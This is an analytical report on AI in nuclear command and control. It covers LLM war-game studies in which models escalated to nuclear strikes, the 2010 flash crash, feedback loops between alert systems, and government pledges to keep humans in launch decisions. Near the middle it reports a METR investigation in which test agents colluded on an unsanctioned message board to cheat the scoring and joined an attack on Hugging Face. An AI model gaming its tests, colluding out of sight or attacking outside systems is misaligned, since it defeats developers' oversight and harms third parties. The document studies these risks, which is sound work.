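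The ship report was not a missile alert either. No sensor had detected an attack, nobody had to decide within half an hour, and boarding the ship would have revealed the truth, though with serious consequences. The report is indirectly relevant to nuclear alerts because, like a forecast of war, the belief that China was shipping nuclear weapons parts through a war zone could have made a false missile alarm more convincing. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of this kind of false confidence and recommends that governments also examine AI in conventional and intelligence systems, because their output reaches nuclear decision-makers too. The ship report supports that advice, since a review limited to nuclear command and control would have missed this analyst's chatbot.

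Many more people will be able to make the same mistake. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give leading AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff, at all classification levels. US officials told CNN that AI tools and safety standards vary across the government.

### The first simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five language models in simulated crises between eight invented countries, and published the results in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. On each turn, the model chose each country's actions from a list that ranged from waiting and negotiating to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions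 and avoid harm.

Those models are now several generations old, and the result also depended on the set-up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to the same game and found far less escalation. A careful user may therefore be able to make a model less escalatory, but two officers with the same model could also get very different advice.

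### Payne's nuclear games

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a more demanding test in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

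Payne modelled the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had a larger army and 347 warheads. Seven scenarios gave reasons for the crisis, such as a test of an alliance or a race for rare minerals.

On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an action and chose its actual action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

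The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to where they had started. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and ten involved nuclear weapons. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The value was 125 for an alert that nuclear weapons were under consideration, 450 for a tactical strike on a military target, 850 for a threat against major cities, and 1,000 for an attack on the capital and population centres.

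After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action. A side won outright once its lead reached 5 points. Payne also added accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident would know. At 10 percent a turn, the chance of at least one accident in ten such turns is 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). Payne reports accidents in 86 percent of the games.

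The table gives his percentages as counts. In the first four rows, a model's game against itself is counted twice, once for each side. The last two rows exclude these games.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached nuclear signalling (125) | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Reached the level of a tactical strike (450) | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Reached a threat against cities (850) | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
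| Reached full nuclear war (1,000) | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14, both by accident |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Payne writes that players used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. That figure may be too high, because it seems to count every game in which a player reached level 450 or above, and two of the higher levels, 850 and 950, are threats. Payne reports that players made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three separate games and no strike followed in any of them, the share falls to 17 of 21, or 81 percent, which is still very high.

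None of the models chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any of them took was to return forces to their starting positions, which they did in about 7 percent of their moves. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25 percent of the time.

### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 games ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at that point won. The models had this information from the start.

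GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median of its highest level per game was 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward without using them) in open-ended games and 900 in deadline games. It reached the level of a tactical strike in one of its five open-ended games (counting the game against itself once) and in all eight of its deadline games.

This is unlikely to be luck, even with so few games. GPT-5.2 reached that level in 9 of 13 games. There are 715 ways to pick 9 games out of 13, and only 5 of them include all eight deadline games. If the type of game made no difference, the chance of this result would be:

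5 / 715 ≈ 0.7 percent

In one of the deadline games, GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint against Gemini for 18 turns. On turn 19 it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then raised this by three steps to full nuclear war. In the other case, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, one step below full war, and an accident raised it to full war. In some footnotes Payne writes that GPT-5.2 chose full war, but his main text gives the choices it actually made. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game.

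Claude's median highest level was around 850 in games both with and without a deadline, but it won far less often with a deadline because GPT-5.2 no longer held back.

A tester who had run only the open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 the safest of the three. Payne suspects that this is a result of its training, in which people rate the model's answers and the developers adjust it to produce more of what the raters like. This might teach the model to prefer restraint until restraint means certain defeat. He cannot prove this from outside OpenAI, but whatever the cause, testing a model under one set of conditions can miss how it behaves under others.

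The deadline itself may not be the cause, because Payne did not run the same scenario with and without one, and the deadline scenarios also had higher stakes. In one of them, he told the models that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". In another, defeat meant the end of the regime, and he added that "all options must be considered". All three full nuclear wars happened in these two scenarios.

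National survival was not at stake in the scenario about mining rights, yet GPT-5.2 still reached the level of a tactical strike or higher in both of its deadline games. Existential danger therefore cannot explain the whole change. But the side with less territory on turn 15 would lose everything, so this winner-takes-all rule could be the cause as much as the shortage of time. The obvious next experiment is to run one scenario many times and change only the deadline.

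A seven-minute deadline limits how long a president can think, but the models in Payne's games could write as much on the last turn as on the first. All that changed was the number of turns left and what happened when they ran out. The games therefore measured how the models reacted to the description of a deadline. An officer who types "we have four minutes" into a prompt might unknowingly trigger the same reaction.

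### How far to trust the games

Payne had the models play leaders with written biographies, one of whom was "unpredictable" and had a high tolerance for risk. A model that makes dramatic threats may be continuing the story as the prompt invites. Payne answers that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. This is a good reply to the claim that the roles explain the differences between models. But the prompts may still explain the overall level of violence, since every model read prompts in which backing down led to disaster.

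The scoring also favored escalation. Territory went to the side that escalated further, so a side that conceded more than its opponent lost ground. The models were not shown the numerical values, but they were shown how territory shifted after every turn and could learn from it. Another rule gave threats against cities much less weight until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The game also counted no civilian deaths, and a side could win by destroying the other. Under those rules, the complete absence of concessions is less surprising than Payne makes it sound.

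*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, questions the accident rule. Its joking title refers to the game's three full wars, two of which came from the rule and only one from a model's decision. Accidents in the game could only make things worse, whereas real ones can also have no effect. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 led to engines starting and a few aircraft taking off, but none turned a warning into an attack on cities, as Payne's rule did. The two accidental wars are therefore better evidence about the rule than about GPT-5.2, although the model did choose actions that left it one accident away from full war.

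Payne had no human players for comparison. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts, and their behaviour changed a lot with the wording of the scenario. But those were older models in a different game. In 2018, the political scientist Reid Pauly published a study of old American war games and found that the officials and officers who played them were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. However, they were not playing for points. Some human players would probably also fire a tactical weapon on the last turn if that was the only way to win Payne's game, but nobody has tested how many would.

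The sample of models is also limited. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, and Gemini 3 Flash is faster and cheaper than the largest model of its generation. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and says that some of the follow-up work has begun.

Payne acknowledges that nobody proposes letting a language model launch nuclear weapons. Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, objects in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that the fear of AI launching weapons draws attention away from more likely dangers. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, Biddle (2026) makes a similar complaint about the debate over rogue AI and points out that the ship error happened under direct human supervision.

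They are right that the games test an unlikely use, since the models decided whether to strike, which no government wants them to do. In the ship case, a model made an identification and people decided how to respond. The games still matter for advice, because a model that drafts options for a commander also chooses which ones to present. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to showing that AI is safe for nuclear decisions. GPT-5.2 is an example of how large that difference could be, though its cause is uncertain.

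### Misleading leaders without a false statement

The ship report misled people because it was false. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI could also contribute to a nuclear war by providing accurate information. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin works on technology and security policy. In their view, a system could do this just by giving leaders more reports and warnings than they can take in when their judgement is already unreliable, without launching anything, recommending a strike or intending harm.

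The main weakness Slovic and Lin have in mind is "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims. They describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about an invented ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a large city would end the war sooner and save American troops. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million.

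| What participants saw | Share who preferred a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| Only the strike that kills 100,000 | 31.6 percent |
| Only the strike that kills 2 million | 27.6 percent |
| Both strikes side by side | 40 percent for one or the other, including 5.1 percent for the larger |

Support was only four percentage points lower for a strike that killed twenty times as many people. If each group had about 1,500 people, that difference is probably not due to chance, so the death toll mattered, but very little. When people saw both strikes together, support for the larger one nearly disappeared and the smaller one looked moderate, so total support for nuclear use rose.

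All the casualty figures in the experiment were clear, and participants did not have to doubt them. Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate AI would not be enough to protect leaders from bad judgement. They want institutional safeguards that still hold when a leader feels pressed to act.

The psychology is well supported, but its extension to AI has not been tested experimentally, since no participant received information from a machine. The participants were also members of the public with no responsibility for the result. A president with military advisers might think differently, but would also have far less time than someone filling in a survey.

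The result about presenting two strikes side by side applies most directly to nuclear command and control. In Bruce Blair's timeline of an American launch decision, the president hears about the threat and the options in roughly one minute. Whoever prepares that briefing decides which options appear together. If a language model drafted it and added a very destructive option for completeness, the others could look more acceptable, and a fact-check would find no errors. According to Slovic and Lin, the Pentagon is reviewing how to offer the president more nuclear options in a crisis, so the list may grow anyway.

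They also imagine a case closer to alert assessment, in which AI correctly detects that an enemy's mobile missile launchers are moving and a worried official sees this as possible preparation for an attack. Any mistake would be in the official's interpretation, since launchers also move for exercises, for repairs, or to hide because their owner fears an attack. A system that reports every movement within seconds gives officials more movements to interpret, usually without the reasons for them.

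### Judging the warning itself

No language model in these experiments had to judge whether a warning was true. Payne's first-strike scenario comes closest. He told each side that its intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the other was in the final stage of preparing a massive nuclear attack. A duty officer at NORAD has to judge whether such a report is right, but Payne's models received it as a fact. The 30 actions they could choose from did not include waiting for a second sensor or asking where the report came from. Reconnaissance flights appear on the list only as part of a border incursion.

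Even so, on the fourth turn of a game against Gemini, Claude wrote that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations as preparations for a first strike, and it chose to de-escalate. Stanislav Petrov had a similar kind of doubt in 1983. GPT-5.2 noted in one game that the time pressure could bias its assessment towards the worst case, but it later ended that game with nuclear strikes. A model can therefore express a sensible doubt without acting on it, so an officer should not take a well-phrased caveat as proof of careful judgement.

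The models' predictions are better evidence of how they assess an opponent than their moves are, because a prediction is a judgement about what the other side is about to do. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 percent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 percent and Gemini's 51 percent. More worryingly, 6 percent of Claude's predictions, 8 percent of Gemini's and 11 percent of GPT-5.2's were at least 200 points too low.

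Some of those misses came shortly before a defeat. Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of a 12-turn game. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude read as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it said, shortly before a devastating nuclear attack. In these games, the losing model expected GPT-5.2 to hold back again because its earlier threats had come to nothing. Warning crews, who have only ever seen false alarms, face a similar temptation. Discussion of AI in this field mostly concerns false alarms, but these games produced something more like missed attacks.

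In a direct test of alert assessment, unlike in Payne's games, researchers would give a model sensor readings, reports and contradictory details from invented events, and ask it how likely a real attack is. They could then count false alarms and missed attacks. They should repeat each case with different stated deadlines and political backgrounds, because the answer should depend on the evidence, not on whether the prompt includes a four-minute deadline. By the 3/*p* rule, showing an error rate below 1 percent would take about 300 cases without an error for each combination of deadline and background.

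The famous false alarms would make poor test cases for language models. Their training data almost certainly include Petrov's story, so a model that dismisses a report of five missiles launched from Montana may be repeating a known answer. Researchers would have to invent alarms unlike any in the published record, and these would have the usual weakness of simulations.

A language model could still help the people who assess alerts, for example by finding the launch notice that explains a rocket. An officer can check that in seconds if the display links to the notice. The identification of the ship's cargo was much harder to check, because the chatbot had combined several sources and officials had to trace the claim back to them. They had until the boarding began to do this, while the duty teams at NORAD have about three minutes to assess an alert.

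## Automated systems that react to one another

In Payne's war games, each model chose its moves partly by predicting the other's. Automated systems that react to one another can cause harm even when each works as intended. The best-documented case comes from the stock market.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indexes fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

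Two American regulators, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares, investigated and released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints the summary.

Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's debts, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company's program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions.

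| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000; the E-Mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically pauses trading in the E-Mini for five seconds |
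| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and soon begins to rise |
| about 2:51 | The selling program finishes, with prices rising rapidly |
| about 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

Some individual shares kept falling after the E-Mini had started to recover. The first drop had automatically paused many firms' trading programs so that staff could check whether the prices were real, and some firms then stopped trading altogether. Orders to sell at any price met placeholder bids that market makers had entered only to satisfy a rule, and some shares sold for a penny. Others sold for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40.

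### No program had to malfunction

The selling program followed the rule its users had set, which treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But the high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, and the program responded by selling faster.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this could get out of hand. Suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands *h* times within a minute, counting the first sale. Each sale then adds *h* to the volume, and the 9 percent rule produces this many further sales in the next minute:

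further sales = 0.09 × *h*

If *h* is 5, the result is 0.45, and the effect of an extra sale soon fades. With the same program but an *h* of 12, the result is 1.08, so each minute's sales cause slightly larger sales a minute later.

The traders' programs had apparently not changed their behaviour either. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared E-Mini trades on 6 May with those of the previous three days. High-frequency traders adjusted their holdings to price changes in the same way during the crash as before it. Together, they and the slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The official report is not fully independent of this study, since the regulators drew on an early version of it.

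An engineer who tested the selling program on recorded trades would probably have found nothing wrong, because recorded trades do not react to new orders. Running new warning software silently has the same weakness, because an enemy cannot respond to answers that go only to a log.

The cause of the crash remains in dispute. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the company that runs the futures exchange, put the day's volume at 5.7 million contracts, which makes the fund company's sale only about 1.3 percent of the total. He also said that the exchange's markets had functioned properly, though his company had an interest in saying so.

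According to Nautilus, American authorities later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders he never meant to complete. He pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing, but a very fast sale in a nervous market could explain the fall without his orders. *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same main title, offers "suggestive evidence" that the traders who normally keep prices aligned across markets had stopped doing so. That would have left the seller dependent on the buyers in one market.

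CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". None of the rival explanations requires a faulty program. If Sarao's orders mattered, it was because other programs reacted to them as designed.

### The "flash war" argument

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, fears that armed forces could have a similar accident, a "flash war". *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, his 2016 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact unexpectedly and where one failure quickly leads to another. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators faced some 2,000 alarms and took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open.

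Everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, but an armed force has an enemy that keeps its own systems secret and may send false data or exploit reactions it has learned to predict. Competition also pushes both sides to react faster, since each fears losing if it is slower. Scharre told 80,000 Hours in a podcast interview that even if American systems work well in tests, nobody knows how they might interact with the enemy's. He added that war has no equivalent of the market's circuit breakers, as he had already argued in Foreign Policy (2018).

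Bläsius expects such chain reactions on the internet as well as between weapons. In passages of his 2026 book that Marischka quotes, one AI system carries out a cyberattack, others detect and imitate it, and the attacks quickly grow stronger. An attacker can fire a missile only once but can repeat a cyberattack as often as it likes. Bläsius also warns of attacks and counterattacks between fully autonomous weapons, but says today's systems may not yet be capable of this.

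A flash war would not require fully autonomous weapons. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), wrote a fictional history in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange even though neither side has deployed such weapons. Their story is not evidence, but a war in which leaders approve the decisive steps is more plausible than one that machines fight alone.

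The political scientist Paul Bracken described a slower version in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983). American and Soviet sensors monitored the other side's forces so closely that, in his view, the two warning systems had in effect become one. If American forces went on alert, Soviet sensors would detect it and Soviet commanders would take precautions, which American sensors would detect in turn. Both sides could intend every step as defensive. Bracken saw a parallel in the summer of 1914, when one army's mobilisation led others to mobilise.

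### A model of two alert systems

Bracken's argument depends less on speed than on how strongly each side reacts, as a simple model illustrates, again with invented numbers. For each step that country B raises its readiness above normal, country A raises its own by 1.3 steps. For each step that A raises its readiness, B raises its own by 0.7 steps. If one side's readiness falls, the other's falls in proportion.

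Suppose that a false alarm leads A to go up one step. B goes up 0.7 steps, and A's next level is:

0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91

Each round is smaller than the one before, so the disturbance dies away. Now suppose that B answers with 0.9 instead:

0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17

Each round is now larger than the last, and after ten rounds A's readiness has grown nearly fivefold.

| Rounds | A's steps above normal if B answers with 0.7 | If B answers with 0.9 |
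|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 4.81 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 23.1 |

B's average reaction to A's steps can rise without B becoming more aggressive. For example, B may always answer a step it detects with one of its own, but detect only 70 percent of A's steps. If more accurate software raises this to 90 percent, B's average reaction rises from 0.7 to 0.9 steps for each step A takes, even though its policy has not changed.

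Neither country can find the problem by testing its own system alone. A's engineers can feed in simulated reports about B and confirm that their system responds to each step with 1.3 steps of its own. B's engineers can test their system the same way. But with A at 1.3, the tipping point for B is 1/1.3, or about 0.77, and only someone who knows both countries' reactions can tell whether B is above it. Both countries have reason to keep their reactions secret, since an enemy could exploit them. A can hire a team to play B, but the team has to guess how strongly B reacts, and if it guesses 0.7, the exercise will look safe even if the real figure is above 0.77.

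A can still make the pair safer without knowing B's reaction. If A cuts its own reaction from 1.3 to 1, the product of the two falls to 0.9 even after B's change, and disturbances die away again. But A will then be less prepared if B really is getting ready to attack.

The disturbance can also do harm when the product is below 1. In a crisis, neither side may want to stand down first. If A keeps every step it has taken, and each step leads to a further 0.91, A's readiness climbs towards:

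1 + 0.91 + 0.91² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.91) ≈ 11 steps

The first step could also come from a third party. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) describes how, in 2016, a website falsely reported an Israeli nuclear threat against Pakistan. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry then denied the report, which in the model counts as a reaction of about zero.

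### The agents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using computer security problems to test AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. It had put the agents in separate environments, but METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that they had acted together in ways their developers had not intended (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

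According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat in the test, and about 700 joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards had worked, so their report is better evidence of what the agents did than of why nobody stopped them sooner.

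General-purpose agents can therefore create connections that no engineer built. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed what the group did. The 3/*p* rule applies only to independent trials, and 1,200 agents that share their discoveries may amount to far fewer than 1,200 independent trials.

These findings do not transfer directly to a classifier that sorts missile tracks. It cannot send messages or make plans, so it affects other systems only through the connections people give it. The trading programs of 2010 are a closer comparison, because the selling program followed only a fixed rule and still became part of a harmful loop. A classifier could become part of a similar loop if its output automatically raised a force's readiness and the enemy's sensors detected the change.

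The agents are more relevant to software that might one day gather and summarise reports for a crisis conference. Several such agents could pass on the same mistaken claim, and officers might take their agreement as confirmation. But the incident is weak evidence that a flash war could happen, because the agents cooperated, while a flash war needs systems that respond to each other's hostile moves.

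### How fast a nuclear loop could run

The main objection to the comparison with the stock market is that nuclear alert levels change much more slowly than trades. Trading programs can react within thousandths of a second, without human approval. Changes in nuclear alert require people to act, and many take hours or longer because crews have to load bombers, take submarines out of port or drive mobile missiles out of their bases. If each round of the model took six hours, ten rounds would last two and a half days. Leaders would have time to talk to each other and to notice that both sides were only reacting.

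Scharre accepts much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that missiles and aircraft still need time to travel, so an exchange of missiles might take several hours. He thinks war too fast for people to manage may be 30 or 40 years away, except in cyberspace, where attacks can unfold within minutes or seconds. There is no nuclear equivalent of machine-speed trading, and the flash-war argument is weakest where it implies there is one.

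Some steps can take only minutes, though. In June 1980, two minutes after false numbers appeared on a screen, Strategic Air Command told its bomber crews to start their engines. Missiles in silos can be launched within minutes, and a country that launches on warning could go from a false alarm to war in a single round. Feedback between rivals adds little to that step, because it needs several rounds to build. It matters more in the days before a false alarm, because raised readiness on both sides makes the alarm easier to believe.

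Human involvement slows the loop without necessarily weakening it. A general whose war plan answers every enemy step with one 1.3 times as large affects the product just as a computer with that setting would. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that human involvement "may only delay rather than prevent" escalation unless all sides have a way to halt it. This undervalues delay, which gives people time to depart from the plan. In October 1973, during a war in the Middle East, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide. Soviet leaders discussed it and decided not to respond with an alert of their own.

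In the edited collection *AI, Space, Nuclear Risks and Arms Control* (Hegewisch, 2026), Tobias Fella and Lucian Bumeder distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. Escalation is accidental when someone or something uses nuclear weapons without the leader's decision, and inadvertent when the leader decides to use them but acts on wrong information or in a conflict that neither side meant to take that far. Fella and Bumeder expect leaders to guard against accidental escalation because they work hard to gain control of their forces and do not want to give it away. A nuclear flash war would probably be inadvertent, since each leader would make a real decision after days of reacting to the other side.

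Forecasting software could strengthen this kind of feedback. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks and the movements of American leaders. Scharre says the data were bogus because the KGB judged its agents by how much they reported. Even if two rivals each ran such a program with good data, each program could still count the other country's precautions as signs of an attack, including precautions that its own forecast had provoked. The predicted risk could not rise much faster than the tracked forces moved, unless the programs also used signs that change within seconds, such as radio or network traffic.

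### What could serve as a brake

The five-second pause in 2010 had several features that war lacks. It applied to everyone who traded the E-Mini, and the exchange had set the conditions for it in advance. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that nobody could complete a trade during the pause, but traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. Information therefore kept flowing. The exchange then restarted the market with an auction.

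The pauses protected the individual firms that used them, but together they removed buyers from the market and worsened the fall in some shares. A government that stopped answering messages in a crisis while it checked its own data could do similar damage, because its rival would have to guess what the silence meant.

Nuclear powers do not act through a central body like a stock exchange, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. The closest equivalent may be a physical barrier that both sides can observe. Fella and Bumeder give the example of keeping warheads in central storage, away from the units that would fire them. Moving the warheads takes time, which lengthens each round of reactions, and a rival can watch for the transport. But stored warheads are easier to destroy in a surprise attack, so a country that fears such an attack may refuse to store them this way.

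Governments can weaken a reaction by sending messages that explain the step that caused it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. Fella and Bumeder recommend that governments at war announce limited aims, for instance by saying that they do not intend to overthrow the other government. Such messages depend on trust, and they have to reach the right people, which Norway's launch notice did not do in 1995.

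Some governments may not want a reliable way to stop escalation. As Fella and Bumeder point out, a country with weaker conventional forces can deter a stronger enemy partly through the risk that a war would get out of control. An agreement that removed this risk would leave the weaker country less protected.

A country can slow escalation without anyone else's consent by limiting what its own software may do. For example, it could let automated warnings raise readiness by one step at most, and require people to find new evidence before going further. In the model, A would stay at one step while people looked for that evidence, even with B answering at 0.9. A's engineers could test this limit on their own, whereas they could not test the combined behaviour of two rival systems that way.

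## Rules that reserve the launch decision for humans

Several governments have promised that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2025) finds that efforts to govern AI in nuclear forces still centre on this point. But some of the promises cover only the order to fire, while others also cover the detection, assessment and advice that lead up to it.

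### The Western promises and the understanding with China

In June 2022, Britain promised in its defence AI strategy that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of how it uses AI. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects this and similar statements. The British promise is about authority over the weapons, so a prime minister who gives the order has political control even if software produced the warning that led to it.

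A month later, Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). They wrote the paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and lead to disarmament. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise well beyond the launch, because a report of incoming missiles is plainly critical to informing a president.

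The American Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 used almost the same words, but a later administration can replace a posture review. The United States also included the promise in the first version of a declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it from the version that other countries endorsed that November.

American law is narrower. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and names three: the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The list does not include assessing alerts. The act for fiscal 2026 has nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its adoption, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

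On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had not said this jointly with the United States before. But the statement is a political understanding with no means of checking compliance, and it covers only the decision itself, not the assessment of alerts that informs it.

### The United Nations vote and Russia's position

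The broadest text is *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that Mexico proposed and the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. In it, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, which are usually defined to include early warning. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

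The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and Mexico's delegate assured the others that this one created no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

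Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, report that the three Western powers objected that the resolution left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. The resolution does mention only benefits for disarmament, but that is a weak reason to oppose human control, which the three had already promised. The resolution also credits the 2022 wording only to France and Britain, although the United States had signed the same paper. The Trump administration may not have wanted to repeat its predecessor's promise.

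Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly did. Fella and Bumeder, in the collection edited by Hegewisch, list Russia with Pakistan, North Korea and Israel as countries that have made no statement guaranteeing a human in the loop, but Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for its president. The doctrine also allows nuclear use once Russia has reliable information that ballistic missiles are attacking it. It doesn't define "reliable", so the quality of the alert assessment matters a great deal.

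The five-yearly review of the NPT in spring 2026 produced no agreement on AI. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, reports that only Russia opposed the wording on AI in nuclear command and that the final draft left it out. The conference then failed to agree on any document, which Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute mainly to a dispute between the United States and Iran. Settling that dispute would not have restored the AI wording.

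Presidents Trump and Xi apparently made no new promise about nuclear weapons when they met in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted limits on it, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

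| Commitment | Status | Covers the launch decision | Covers detection, assessment and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | National policy | Yes | No |
| British, French and American paper, July 2022 | Political promise | Yes | Yes, where "critical to informing" a decision |
| American posture review, October 2022 | Policy of the Biden administration | Yes | Yes, in similar words |
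| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Political understanding | Yes | No |
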